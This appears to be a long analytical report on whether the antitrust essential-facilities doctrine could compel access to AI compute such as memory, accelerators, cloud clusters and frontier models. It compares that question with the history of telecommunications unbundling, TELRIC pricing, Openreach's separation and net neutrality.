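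Suppose the satellites cost $10 billion and the company expects to earn $13 billion from internet service. If it had to share them with competing providers, it might earn only $8 billion and would not build them. If it only had to carry other firms' telephone services, it would still earn $13 billion and would build them. The extra profit from a telephone monopoly, say $0.5 billion, would not affect its decision.

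Hovenkamp would therefore leave primary refusals alone unless another body of law, such as patent law or sector regulation, denied the owner the right to exclude. He would judge secondary refusals by the test for tying, the practice of making customers who want one product take another as well, and would require the plaintiff to show appreciable foreclosure in the second market. He argues that most complaints about large platforms concern secondary refusals, and that American courts reject them under rules designed to protect investment in cases of primary refusal.

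The distinction reduces the investment problem without removing it. If the satellite company expected only $9.8 billion from internet service, the extra $0.5 billion from telephone calls would decide whether it built the satellites. Such cases are probably uncommon, because they arise only when a project would lose money without the profits from excluding competitors in a second market and make money with them. But after a successful launch, a court would find it hard to tell whether the company would have built the satellites without those profits.

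Another reply is that a monopolist seldom gains from a secondary refusal. If a bridge owner can charge railways whatever the crossing is worth to them, it earns that profit whichever railway carries the freight, so it benefits from letting the most efficient one do so. Nachbar makes a related point about platforms, which he thinks have little incentive to deny access merely to expand into more competitive markets. The argument is weaker if a regulator caps the toll, because the owner can then recover the lost profit by running the trains itself, or if today's customer might one day build a competing bridge. Nikolas Guggenberger, another contributor to *Essential Digital Facilities*, regards the claim that monopolists have no reason to take over neighbouring markets as one of several myths about the doctrine.

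Other defenders, such as Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller, whose work Nachbar discusses, emphasise the benefits of sharing. They would apply the doctrine more readily to infrastructure that many people can use at once and that supports a wide range of other activities, such as roads and communications networks. The argument is strongest for a facility with spare capacity. If a road is full, another driver slows everyone else, and a court that orders sharing of a full facility also has to decide who gets priority.

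Nachbar and Hovenkamp disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both want courts to examine why a firm refused to deal and what harm followed. Nachbar thinks ordinary monopolisation law can do this without a special doctrine. Hovenkamp counters that American courts do not apply ordinary law to a firm acting alone, because the Trinko line of cases requires facts close to those of Aspen Skiing.

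Both legal systems also give firms a reason not to open their facilities. Under Aspen Skiing, a firm risks liability if it stops dealing with a competitor, and under Android Auto, it risks liability if it builds a facility for others and then turns some of them away. A cautious owner can reduce both risks by keeping its facility private from the start. How many would do so depends on how much they earn from outside customers, since a firm that needs this revenue to pay for its facility can hardly afford to keep it private.

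## Whether AI compute meets the legal test

Most cloud companies rent out much of what they build, so Europe's strict test for facilities built only for the owner's use will rarely apply to them. But neither American nor European law requires a firm acting alone to deal with a rival unless the firm has substantial market power, and most complaints about compute would probably fail on that requirement.

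### Four candidate facilities

At least four things in the AI supply chain could count as an essential facility: high-bandwidth memory, accelerators, the large clusters that cloud companies rent out, and the best closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its cloud partners. Roughly the same five questions apply to each under the American and European tests.

| Question | High-bandwidth memory | Accelerators | Large rented clusters | Served frontier models |
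|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm control it? | No. SK Hynix has over half the market, Samsung and Micron most of the rest | Nearly. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of computing power | No. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter | No. Anthropic, the leader in business use, has about a third |
| Can rivals reproduce or replace it? | Hardly. New factories take years | Partly. Large buyers can use other chips, but small ones depend on Nvidia's software | Yes, given money and time | Largely. Open models are about four months behind |
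| Has the owner refused access? | No known case | No proven case, apart from export controls | No known case of refusing a competitor | Yes, to Windsurf and Cursor |
| Could the owner supply more? | Very little before new factories open | Only by making other buyers wait | Only if it has spare machines | Usually, since it serves similar customers |
| Does it compete with the buyer? | Rarely | Increasingly | Often | Often |
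| Likely result | Fails, mainly for lack of a refusal or a motive | Closest on control, but lacks a refusal | Fails on control | Fails on control |

The hardest inputs to replace come from firms with little reason to shut out their customers. The clearest refusals to supply came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models have close substitutes.

SK Hynix, for example, sells memory to accelerator designers but has no significant accelerator business of its own. If it refused to supply AMD, it would lose a customer and gain nothing. Commercial Solvents, by contrast, cut off Zoja because Commercial Solvents had itself started to make the same drug. A memory company with market power is more likely to charge everyone more than to refuse supply, and a duty to supply competitors does not address a high price that they all pay. Samsung is a partial exception, because it also manufactures chips for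 other firms and could favour designers who use its factories.

Nvidia comes closest to controlling an input on its own. Its 60% share of the world's AI computing power is below the 70% that American courts usually look for, but the share depends on which chips are counted. If a quarter of that power came from chips that most customers can only rent from the designer, such as Google's, and a court excluded them, Nvidia's share would rise to 80%. The OECD suggests that authorities could also measure shares of forward orders, because last year's sales soon go out of date. That might lower Nvidia's share, since Anthropic and other large buyers now order from several suppliers. Japan's competition authority, whose study the OECD summarises, expects Nvidia to keep its lead in training but sees room for more competition in inference in the longer term.

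Nvidia also has some reason to favour itself. Slawson notes in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that the company builds its own models and has rented servers from Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease to AI developers at a premium. But every successful AI developer that uses Nvidia's chips will want more of them, so Nvidia has a much stronger motive to sell these customers extra products than to turn them away.

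### When several firms share control

American courts have generally refused to add up the market shares of independent firms to find a "shared monopoly". Each firm may turn a customer away unless the firms have agreed or conspired. The railways at St. Louis lost because they had combined to own the terminals. If five cloud companies separately refused the same start-up, each for its own reasons, the start-up would have no such combination to challenge in court.

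European law has more room for shared control. Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more" firms, and the EU courts recognise collective dominance, in which several firms behave on the market as if they were one. They need not have an agreement. In the Airtours merger case (2002), the court now called the General Court set out what a group needs if it is to keep prices high without one:

- Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
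- A firm that breaks ranks must expect the others to retaliate.
- Customers and outside competitors must be unable to undermine the policy.

High-bandwidth memory is the best candidate for collusion, with three sellers, very high margins and a long wait for new factories. But contracts are negotiated privately, so manufacturers can't easily see each other's prices. Samsung is trying to take the lead from SK Hynix with HBM4, and Nvidia is a large enough customer to make them compete for its orders. The three firms also have quite different market shares, and the OECD notes that collusion is usually less likely when shares are unequal.

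A secret agreement is easier to punish, if investigators can find one. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for their part in a cartel that coordinated ordinary-memory prices between 1998 and 2002, and it did not need a theory of collective dominance.

The case against the cloud companies is weaker. SpaceX cut its rents by 20% to 35% for small customers when new supply was on the way, as a competitor would. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, but these investments mainly link a cloud to a developer and give the clouds little control over one another's prices.

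PYMNTS's *Infrastructure Routing Control* (2026) proposes that enforcement begin, without first identifying a monopolist, when a firm controls a layer of computing and energy infrastructure that its rivals have to pass through. This would suit a shortage, when several owners can each have power over customers with nowhere else to go. However, a customer does not have to pass through any particular cloud if another has machines to rent, so a court would still have to examine the alternatives, which is much of the work of measuring market power.

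### Chips and bridges

A railway bridge that carries ten trains a day can carry an eleventh at almost no extra cost, but an hour on a rented accelerator that goes to one customer is no longer available to another. A served model is like the bridge until its batch is full, because the host can add requests at almost no extra cost. After that, as with the rented accelerator, serving one customer takes capacity from another. In the earlier example, one server could write for 164 customers as fast as for one.

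Companies can also build more chips, and JPMorgan expects shipments in 2027 to be more than double those of 2025. Unlike a bridge, which lasts for generations, accelerators fall behind newer chips within a few years, so owners have to keep buying, and each new chip generation gives other firms a chance to catch up.

These differences change what a court can achieve by ordering access. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 accelerators, rents out 600 and runs its own models on the other 400. If a court orders it to give a competitor access to 100, either another tenant or the company's own engineers must give up 100. The company could buy more, but during a shortage it would take them from another buyer. So in a shortage the order mostly moves a fixed supply from one user to another, which is not the kind of benefit Areeda required.

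The comparison is not decisive, because electricity also serves only one user at a time, and the Supreme Court still condemned Otter Tail's refusal to sell it to the towns. The key fact was that no engineering obstacle prevented the company from supplying them. An owner with idle accelerators is in much the same position.

A shortage can also do lasting damage even if the market eventually corrects it. A start-up that cannot get machines for a year may lose its customers for good. Litigation is a poor remedy because it is slow. MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and the appeals court ruled in 1983, and few accelerators would still be worth sharing after nine years.

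### When the data centre is full

A cloud company that turns a competitor away during a shortage can argue that it has no capacity left to rent. If true, this defeats the competitor's claim under the MCI test, which requires that supply be feasible. European law treats a lack of capacity as a possible justification for the refusal.

In 1978, the Court of Justice ruled on how BP had shared out its supplies during a shortage. In the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, BP's Dutch business cut its deliveries to ABG, a purchasing cooperative, by much more than its deliveries to regular customers. The Commission found this abusive, but the Court disagreed, because ABG had been only an occasional customer for some time and BP could put its regular customers first. By this reasoning, a cloud company may honour its five-year contracts before it serves a start-up that rents by the hour. The judgment is a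 weaker defence for a company that puts its own AI products ahead of a regular customer.

A data centre may have no room for new customers even though some of its machines are idle, because tenants have reserved machines they are not using or the owner is holding some back for its own models. A court could ask for usage records and check whether the owner accepted new customers soon after refusing the competitor, and whether the owner's own products also had to make do with less compute.

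The hardest cases arise when the owner moves machines from customers to its own AI models. Slawson applies to them a test that a federal court used in the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook. The plaintiff must show that the monopolist ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, that it still sells the same product to similar customers, and that it gave up short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose. A cloud customer could meet the first two requirements more easily than Verizon's competitors, because cloud companies sell computing power to the public by choice.

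The profit requirement is much harder to meet. Slawson imagines that Microsoft has come to dominate cloud computing:

| What Microsoft does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Cuts off every AI customer except OpenAI while it has spare machines that it could profitably rent out | The customers win |
| Moves their machines to its own AI division, whose model improves substantially | Microsoft wins |
| Moves their machines to its own AI division, whose model hardly improves | Unclear, but Microsoft probably wins |

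In the last case, Microsoft may have been trying to compete or to starve its rivals. The Facebook court required that a predatory motive be the "only conceivable rationale" for the lost profit, so Microsoft could win by showing that it might reasonably have hoped for a better model. Slawson concludes that such suits would be very difficult for plaintiffs to win.

Compute is useful as evidence because it has a market price, so a court can estimate what the owner gave up by not renting it out. At the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour each, 10,000 B200s would bring in about $834 million a year. Slawson suggests that enforcers should look more closely when a dominant supplier keeps adding compute to a model that has stopped improving instead of renting out the machines at a good profit. That would help only if the company published its results or an authority could demand them. Even then, a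 failed experiment would not prove an intention to exclude anyone, because developers often pay for experiments that fail.

### Unequal treatment and the question of dominance

An owner that wants to hold back a competitor can give it slower responses or delay its access to new features, which is harder to challenge as a refusal than denying access outright. Such claims remain possible under American law, since AT&T lost partly for giving MCI inferior connections. But Verizon also gave its competitors poor service, and the Supreme Court found no violation. These different outcomes make it hard for a small software company to know whether suing is worthwhile.

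The European Commission's 2026 guidelines are more useful to an AI developer that already rents compute, as Colossus 1 shows. xAI developed the data centre for its own models, and SpaceX now rents it to Anthropic. If no outside company had ever used the site, Anthropic would have to show that access was indispensable. Because Anthropic is already a customer and competes with Grok, SpaceX could break the rules by cutting it off or imposing unfair terms, even if Anthropic could rent elsewhere.

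But these duties would apply only if SpaceX were dominant. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 4% of the world's working AI compute, far below the 40% at which the Commission begins to seriously consider whether a company is dominant. Anthropic would have to persuade the Commission that the relevant market was much narrower, such as very large linked clusters available for rent at short notice.

A tenant might instead argue that it is locked in. In the case about photocopier parts, the US Supreme Court accepted that parts for a single brand could form a market, because owners could not cheaply switch to another machine. Moving a large AI service between clouds is also slow, as OpenAI's experience with Microsoft suggests. But American courts have since tended to confine this argument to customers who could not have foreseen the problem when they bought. A tenant that signed a contract with a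 90-day notice period could hardly claim that the notice period was unforeseeable.

Windsurf would have had a good complaint if Anthropic had been dominant. Anthropic had built its API for other companies, and it reduced Windsurf's existing access while still supplying Windsurf's competitors. Under the European guidelines, Windsurf would not have had to prove that Claude was indispensable. In the United States, Anthropic could probably have defended itself by arguing that a firm has ordinary reasons not to supply its best models to a direct competitor. But Anthropic had only about a third of business use of model APIs, so a court would probably not have heard either argument.

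### The argument over compute and antitrust

*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield and Hua, 2023) argues that competition lawyers have paid too little attention to compute as an input to AI. Few firms operate at each stage of the supply chain, and entry is expensive at every stage. An advanced chip factory and a new cloud region (a group of data centres that work together) each cost about $10 billion. The paper also argues that compute suits enforcement better than data or talent does. Regulators can count chips, but they struggle to compare the value of two companies' data. They can also order a company to share or sell machines, but they cannot stop employees from leaving after a transfer.

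His point about remedies is strong. His point about measurement is only partly right, because Nvidia's share can be 60% or 80% depending on which chips belong in the market, and counting chips does not settle that. A count also does not show why a company refused to supply someone. High concentration across the supply chain is a good reason for authorities to look at compute, but it does not show that any one cloud company is dominant.

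In a 2025 paper quoted by Bologa, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that market power in AI causes a "double harm" by lowering the wages of displaced workers and raising the price of AI. Suppose an AI service costs $500 a month to provide and can replace a bookkeeper who costs an employer $4,000. If competition brings the price close to $500, the employer saves about $3,500, and its customers may share in the saving. A monopolist could charge $3,900. The bookkeeper would still lose the job, but the employer would save only $100.

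This is a serious reason to worry about market power, but it gives little support to an essential-facilities claim. The employer in the example has access to the service but pays too much for it. American law does not forbid a firm that gained its monopoly lawfully from charging a monopoly price. European law can treat an unfairly high price as an abuse, though such cases are rare. Requiring the firm to grant access would help only if it let in competitors who brought the price down.

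Bologa quotes the concern of Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, that a dominant cloud provider might favour its own AI products through prices, bundling, technical integration or better access to compute. This danger is closer to the doctrine. Bologa also describes the opposing fear that antitrust scrutiny would slow innovation and the adoption of AI.

Sceptics can also find support in Slawson, who argues that two forces help new entrants: the cost of compute keeps falling, and a larger model eventually brings smaller gains, so a latecomer with less money may be able to catch up. Costs have fallen very quickly, but the argument about smaller gains is less convincing. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and it would hardly spend that much if extra compute brought little benefit. The disagreement is largely about time.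 If a rival can buy adequate machines within a year, an access duty will usually arrive too late to help and may discourage investment. But if the leading developers keep outgrowing the world's supply of compute, waiting for the market to correct itself is a much worse option.

### What competition authorities have done

In November 2025, the OECD found no completed enforcement action directly about AI infrastructure. The main cases, most of which were under way by then, involve chip designers more than cloud companies.

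| Authority | Subject | Apparent legal theory | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales practices and acquisitions | Tying, exclusion and merger control | Under investigation |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Arm's licences for processor designs | Monopolisation by refusing or worsening licences | Under investigation |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's position in AI chips | Not yet public | Close to completion in July 2026 |
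| China's market regulator | Nvidia's conduct after buying Mellanox | Breach of merger conditions | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |
| European Commission | Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai | Merger control | Approved; court ruling due on 16 December 2026 |

None of these authorities is publicly relying on an essential-facilities theory. The investigation of Arm comes closest.

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia dates from the Biden administration, and Stan reports that it covers whether the company pressured buyers. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, cites Reuters as reporting that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They have also looked at its purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Seyfferth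 (2026), in *Semafor*, reports that three Justice Department proceedings may involve Nvidia, only one of them an antitrust investigation.

If Nvidia offered customers a better place in the queue for buying its other products, that would be a form of tying. The offer could be very effective during a shortage, because a cloud company that expects $9 an hour from each chip would accept networking equipment it did not want. In a tying case, the government would need to show that Nvidia had market power in accelerators, used it to make customers take a separate product, and harmed competition in the market for that product. It would not need to prove that Nvidia's chips were indispensable.

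French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case about the company itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, notes that the French authority warned in 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA, the Nvidia software that ties developers to its chips. If that dependence is the basis of the case, the closest European precedent may be Microsoft, a case in which competitors needed technical information.

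Arm licenses the processor designs that Qualcomm, Apple and many others use in their chips. In March 2026 it launched its own data-centre processor, according to Tom's Hardware, and so began competing with its customers. Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported two months later that the Federal Trade Commission was examining whether Arm would refuse licences or lower their quality. The pattern resembles Commercial Solvents, where a supplier moved into its customer's business. Arm would also find it harder than a cloud company to defend a refusal by claiming a shortage, because it can license the same design to any number of firms.

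Arm's customers have alternatives, including the processor designs that Intel and AMD use, although switching would mean rewriting software and redesigning chips. The Arm processors at issue work alongside accelerators rather than replacing them, so even a finding against Arm would not settle who must share AI compute. Qualcomm has already tried contract law. Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial* reports that a jury found Arm had breached a licensing agreement and interfered with Qualcomm's relationship with Meta, and awarded $2.

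An earlier dispute about access to Arm's designs began in 2020, when Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $40 billion. Competition authorities feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade the licences of firms whose processors competed with its own. Nvidia offered to keep Arm neutral, but, as Belfield recounts, the European Commission found the commitments inadequate. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022. Merger control let the authorities act before any harm occurred, and without asking whether Arm's designs were indispensable. It did not apply when Arm started to compete with its licensees by developing its own processor.

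China's case also grew out of a merger. In April 2020, its regulator allowed Nvidia to buy Mellanox, which makes equipment that connects servers in data centres. According to the OECD, the conditions included supplying products on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, keeping them compatible with other firms' equipment and protecting competitors' confidential information. These are much like the duties a court might impose on the owner of an essential facility. But Nvidia accepted them in return for approval, so the regulator only has to prove that Nvidia broke them.

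The Run:ai case is about whether the Commission had the power to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips more efficiently. According to the law firm Weil, the case is of wider interest because the purchase was the first deal referred by a national authority that the Commission agreed to review after the Court of Justice restricted such referrals in the Illumina case in September 2024. Nvidia accuses the Commission of disregarding that judgment, according to EUR-Lex.

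At a hearing in March 2026, judges at the EU's General Court asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). After the ruling on 16 December, either side could still appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

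## Open access in telecommunications

Telephone regulators set rules in advance for whom every owner of a local network had to serve and on what terms, whereas competition authorities examine firms one at a time, often years after the conduct they object to. The telephone rules were in force long enough for economists to measure some of their effects.

### Common carriage and the Computer Inquiries

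A common carrier must serve anyone who pays its standard charge. In the United States, this duty applied to railways before Congress extended it to telephone companies. The Communications Act of 1934 requires carriers to charge reasonable rates and not to discriminate between customers, and the telephone regulator, the FCC, enforces these requirements. Sitaraman notes that such rules protect businesses as well as households, including from a carrier that favours one customer over another.

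By the 1960s, independent firms were selling data processing over telephone lines, and the telephone companies were planning to compete with them. Common carriage rules were not enough to govern this competition, and the FCC responded with three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. In 1971 it required the larger telephone companies to sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary. In 1980 it distinguished "basic" service, which moves a customer's information unchanged, from "enhanced" service, which stores or processes it, as voicemail does. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate company, which had to buy transmission on the same published terms as its competitors. In 1986 the FCC began to let telephone companies run both businesses together if they gave competitors equivalent connections.

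Separation makes favouritism easier to see because the subsidiary has to buy its lines openly, but it gives up the savings from running the two businesses as one. Rules of conduct keep those savings, but the regulator then has to look for small differences in treatment inside a single company. Both approaches gave competitors a right to use the lines, and in the 1990s thousands of American internet providers reached their customers over telephone lines they did not own.

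### What the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required

The Computer Inquiries helped firms that sold something other than telephone service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the source of Verizon's duty to share in *Trinko*, opened the local telephone business itself. The established companies, or incumbents, had to offer competitors three things:

- interconnection, so that customers of the two networks could call each other
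- unbundled network elements, which are separate parts of the incumbent's network for lease, above all the local loop, the wire between a customer's home and the local exchange
- the incumbent's finished services for resale, at the retail price minus costs such as marketing and billing that the incumbent avoids

Without interconnection, few people would join a new telephone network, because its first customers could call only one another. Leasing the incumbent's local loops, the lines that run to homes and businesses, let a competitor sell service without first laying its own.

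The companies negotiated terms, and a state commission arbitrated if they could not agree. Congress also gave the regional Bell companies, which had belonged to AT&T until 1984, a reason to cooperate. They could not sell long-distance calls to their local customers until the FCC accepted that they had opened their networks. To meet this condition, some of them cut their charges below the level state commissions had set, according to the FCC's *Review of the Commission's Rules Regarding the Pricing of Unbundled Network Elements* (2003).

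### Pricing a line at forward-looking cost

The Act based lease prices on cost and allowed a reasonable profit, but did not specify how to calculate the cost. The FCC chose total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC). Under the rule, as reproduced on FindLaw, regulators ignore what the incumbent actually spent and estimate what it would cost to provide an element with the most efficient technology now available, taking only the locations of the incumbent's exchanges as given.

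The FCC wanted competitors to make efficient choices between leasing lines and building their own. If leases cost too much, a competitor may needlessly duplicate existing lines. If they cost too little, it may lease even where it could build more cheaply than the lines' owner.

Suppose that an efficient network of one million loops would cost $1 billion to build today, or $1,000 per loop. The regulator assumes that loops last 20 years and that investors require a return of 10% a year. As with a mortgage, the price has to repay the $1,000 with interest in equal yearly amounts:

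yearly payment = construction cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the asset life in years, so the payment is $117.46. If maintenance and a share of overheads add $50, the monthly price is $167.46 ÷ 12, or $13.96. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Case | Construction cost | Asset life | Required return | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1,000 | 20 years | 10% | $13.96 |
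| Shorter life | $1,000 | 10 years | 10% | $17.73 |
| Cheaper technology | $700 | 20 years | 10% | $11.02 |
| Higher return | $1,000 | 20 years | 14.19% | $16.89 |

Halving the asset life raises the price by 27%, while technology that cuts construction costs by 30% lowers it by 21%. Companies therefore fought hard over these inputs. The last row uses the return that Verizon requested in 2005, according to the Florida Public Service Commission. Verizon also wanted to use the asset lives from its own financial reports.

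The calculation's total covers every loop, including those that serve the incumbent's own customers, so a competitor that leases a thousand loops benefits from the scale of the whole network. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also required states to set different prices for at least three zones, because lines cost more to provide in some areas than in others.

Falling equipment prices cause a further problem. Mandy and Sharkey's *Dynamic Pricing and Investment from Static Proxy Models* (2003) showed that a firm will generally miss its target return if regulators recalculate TELRIC prices at intervals shorter than the life of the equipment. In the example, if the incumbent builds at $1,000 per loop and the regulator recalculates after five years using the new cost of $700, the yearly payment drops from $117 to $82 for the remaining 15 years. At a 10% return, all the payments together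 are worth about $834 when the incumbent builds the loop, so it loses $166. A regulator who foresaw the change could make up the loss by allowing about $161 a year for the first five years, but would have to predict how fast technology would improve.

Some economists preferred a rule that adds the incumbent's lost profit to the price of leasing a loop. If the incumbent made $16 a month in profit from each customer, a competitor would pay about $30 for the $14 loop. The incumbent would then earn as much from leasing the loop as from keeping the customer. The FCC rejected this rule because retail prices might include monopoly profits, which competitors would then have to pay.

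TELRIC proved slow to apply. The FCC (2003) acknowledged that state pricing cases often lasted two or three years, and Rhode Island's took four. State commissions typically had to choose between competing cost models with hundreds of inputs. The FCC worried that the method had become a "black box" and that prices differed between states for reasons unrelated to cost. It proposed relying more on the incumbent's actual network, but in 2025 the rule still referred to the most efficient technology available.

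### How the American scheme shrank

Incumbents challenged almost every part of the scheme. In 1999 the Supreme Court confirmed that the FCC could choose the pricing method, but rejected its list of elements because the agency had not properly considered which ones competitors needed. In May 2002 the Court upheld that method, TELRIC, and noted that new competitors had invested $55 billion between 1996 and 2000. Later that month, a federal appeals court in Washington observed that one can learn little about incentives from such totals without knowing what companies would have invested under other rules.

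The FCC then began to roll back its unbundling rules, removing most of them for broadband in 2003. The appeals court overturned more of its rules in 2004, and that December the FCC decided to end the compulsory leasing of switches for homes and small businesses. Many competitors had combined leased loops with leased switches and owned little equipment, so they lost their cheapest way into the market. Early in 2005, two of the regional Bell companies, SBC and Verizon, agreed to buy AT&T and MCI, which had been among the largest of these competitors.

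Later that year, the FCC classified broadband over telephone lines as an "information service", which freed it from common carriage. Competition law offered little help, because the Supreme Court had decided *Trinko* the year before. The duty to lease ordinary copper loops lasted longer, and the federal code still contained the *Pricing of Elements* rules in January 2026.

### Unbundling in Europe and the separation of Openreach

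European regulators kept their access rules as broadband spread. A regulation adopted in 2000 required incumbents throughout the EU to unbundle their local loops. Prices were also based less on hypothetical costs than under TELRIC. According to *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012), incumbents were generally meant to recover their costs and earn a reasonable return, though the details varied by country.

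In Britain, competitors of BT, the former state telephone monopoly, had two main ways to use its network. With bitstream access, BT still ran the connection and the competitor sold it under its own name. With local loop unbundling, the competitor put its own equipment in BT's exchange and controlled the customer's line. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) cites an industry estimate that unbundling cost about £100,000 per exchange, most of which a competitor could not recover if it left.

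BT faced repeated complaints that it discriminated against competitors. In 2005 it agreed to move its local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to treat competitors and BT's own retail business equally. BT kept ownership of Openreach. Nardotto and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had submitted a discrimination claim since the separation.

The lack of complaints does not prove that treatment was equal. Nardotto and colleagues analysed about a million speed tests from 2009 and found that customers of bitstream competitors had connections 17% slower than those of BT's own customers. Critics alleged that BT slowed these connections deliberately, but the difficulty of two companies sharing a line could also explain the gap. BT could not slow unbundled lines in this way because it no longer managed them.

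### What unbundling did for British broadband

Nardotto and colleagues followed BT's 5,587 local exchanges every quarter from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. Competitors moved quickly from reselling BT's connections to running their own:

| How subscribers got broadband | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from BT | 26% | 25% |
| From a competitor using bitstream | 41% | 15% |
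| From a competitor using an unbundled line | 2% | 38% |
| From the cable company | 31% | 22% |

The share of exchanges with at least one unbundling competitor rose from 12% to 36%. The 36% were mostly large urban exchanges, so they covered about 85% of the country's lines. In 2005 an exchange needed about 29,000 lines to support one such competitor. By the end of 2009 it needed about 11,000, and 29,000 lines could support three.

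The share of telephone lines with broadband rose from 36.5% to 62.6% over the same period, but unbundling explains little of the increase. Nardotto and colleagues compared each exchange before and after competitors arrived, controlling for growth common to all exchanges. Unbundling raised take-up by about 2.5 percentage points in the early years, but the effect faded and eventually became negative. A second method, which corrected for competitors choosing the most promising exchanges, estimated a gain of 1.7 points at the end of 2007 and a loss of 4.2 points two years later. Competition from cable raised take-up by two to three points in both years.

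Speed improved much more clearly than take-up. After allowing for factors such as distance from the exchange and time of day, unbundled lines were 19% faster than BT's and 43% faster than bitstream connections. The fastest unbundling competitor, O2, came close to the speed of cable. BT did not offer higher speeds where it faced unbundling competitors, so the gains went to customers who switched. People undecided about getting broadband probably cared more about a cheap basic service than about speed, which may be why take-up changed so little.

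The study contains no price data. BT charged the same prices nationwide, so comparing exchanges could not have shown whether competition forced it to lower them.

### What access rules did to investment

Grajek and Röller studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country's access rules from 0 to 1 by how many of five measures it had adopted, such as full unbundling, bitstream access and separate accounts for the incumbent's network. They measured investment by changes in the value of each company's physical assets.

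They estimated that a 0.5 increase in the score, roughly what the older EU members introduced between 1997 and 2002, cut incumbents' infrastructure by 47% in the long run. Competitors' total infrastructure grew by 96%, but from a much smaller base. In an average country, incumbents' infrastructure fell by €1.1 billion and competitors' rose by €444 million. Across the EU, the net loss was €16.4 billion, or almost 23% of the infrastructure. Each competitor appeared to invest less under stricter rules, so their total grew because there were more of them.

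These results depend heavily on the statistical method. In a simple comparison, Grajek and Röller found no significant effect of access rules on investment. They found that the rules harmed investment only when they accounted for the effect of investment on the rules, since regulators tended to grant easier access where incumbents had invested more. This tendency could hide the harm in a simple comparison, and it would itself discourage investment if incumbents expected it. To separate the two effects, Grajek and Röller had to assume that governments' political positions and the rules in similar countries affected telephone investment only through domestic access rules, which is hard to verify.

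The measures are also crude. The score records whether a rule existed but not how cheap or reliable access was. Physical assets include land and buildings, so a company that sold its offices would appear to have disinvested. Grajek and Röller also disclosed that Deutsche Telekom, an incumbent subject to these rules, had initiated and supported the research. This is a reason to want confirmation from other researchers, though it does not make the result wrong.

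### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nardotto and colleagues measured what customers received in different parts of one country under a single set of rules, so they could not tell whether BT would have built a better network everywhere without those rules. Grajek and Röller compared countries and measured what companies owned, not whether customers got faster or cheaper service. Competitors could have improved the old copper lines while incumbents held back from replacing them.

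The earlier research that Grajek and Röller survey was also divided. A study of five countries concluded that unbundling had not encouraged investment by either incumbents or their competitors, while an American study found that low access prices increased incumbents' investment. A duty to share can discourage investment, but an incumbent that expects a competitor to upgrade its lines may hurry to do so first. *The Role of Competition in Stimulating Telecom Investment* criticises the opponents of unbundling for treating incumbents as ordinary competitive firms when they were essentially monopolists. A monopolist may invest too little even without a duty to share.

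Supporters of unbundling also hoped that competitors would climb a "ladder of investment", starting with resale and eventually building their own networks. British competitors took the middle step, from bitstream to unbundled lines, but built few lines of their own during the study period. Grajek and Röller found little sign of competitors building their own lines elsewhere in Europe.

### Net neutrality as a rule about treatment

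Net neutrality requires internet providers to carry all lawful traffic without blocking or slowing particular websites or services, or favouring those that pay. It resembles common carriage, but when the FCC reintroduced the American rules in 2024, it chose not to use its powers to regulate rates. A provider could charge customers $50 or $100 a month, but it could not slow a video service for competing with its own.

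Such a rule spares the regulator a calculation like TELRIC, but someone still has to detect unequal treatment. In 2008 the FCC acted against the cable company Comcast for secretly interfering with file-sharing programs, after users and journalists detected the interference by testing their own connections. A court overturned that decision in 2010 because the FCC lacked the legal power to make it.

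The FCC has changed its position on its power over broadband several times. The 1996 Act allows common-carrier rules for a "telecommunications service", which transmits information unchanged, but not for an "information service", which lets customers acquire, store or process it. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, as an information service in 2018, and as a telecommunications service again in 2024. On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 rules (*In re MCP No. 185*). Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the law, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

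In March 2025, the full appeals court declined to rehear the case. In August, public interest groups said they would not take it to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re*. State net neutrality laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes, so customers' protection now depends on where they live.

### Why access worked for telephone lines

Access worked best for the local loop, partly because copper wires last for decades. Regulators could spread the cost over many years without much risk that the wire would soon be worthless, and lines that BT had laid for telephone calls could also carry broadband. The switches and broadband equipment attached to the wires changed faster, and the American access rules for them were the first to end. Accelerators lose most of their value within a few years, so small errors in their assumed life would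 change the access price a great deal.

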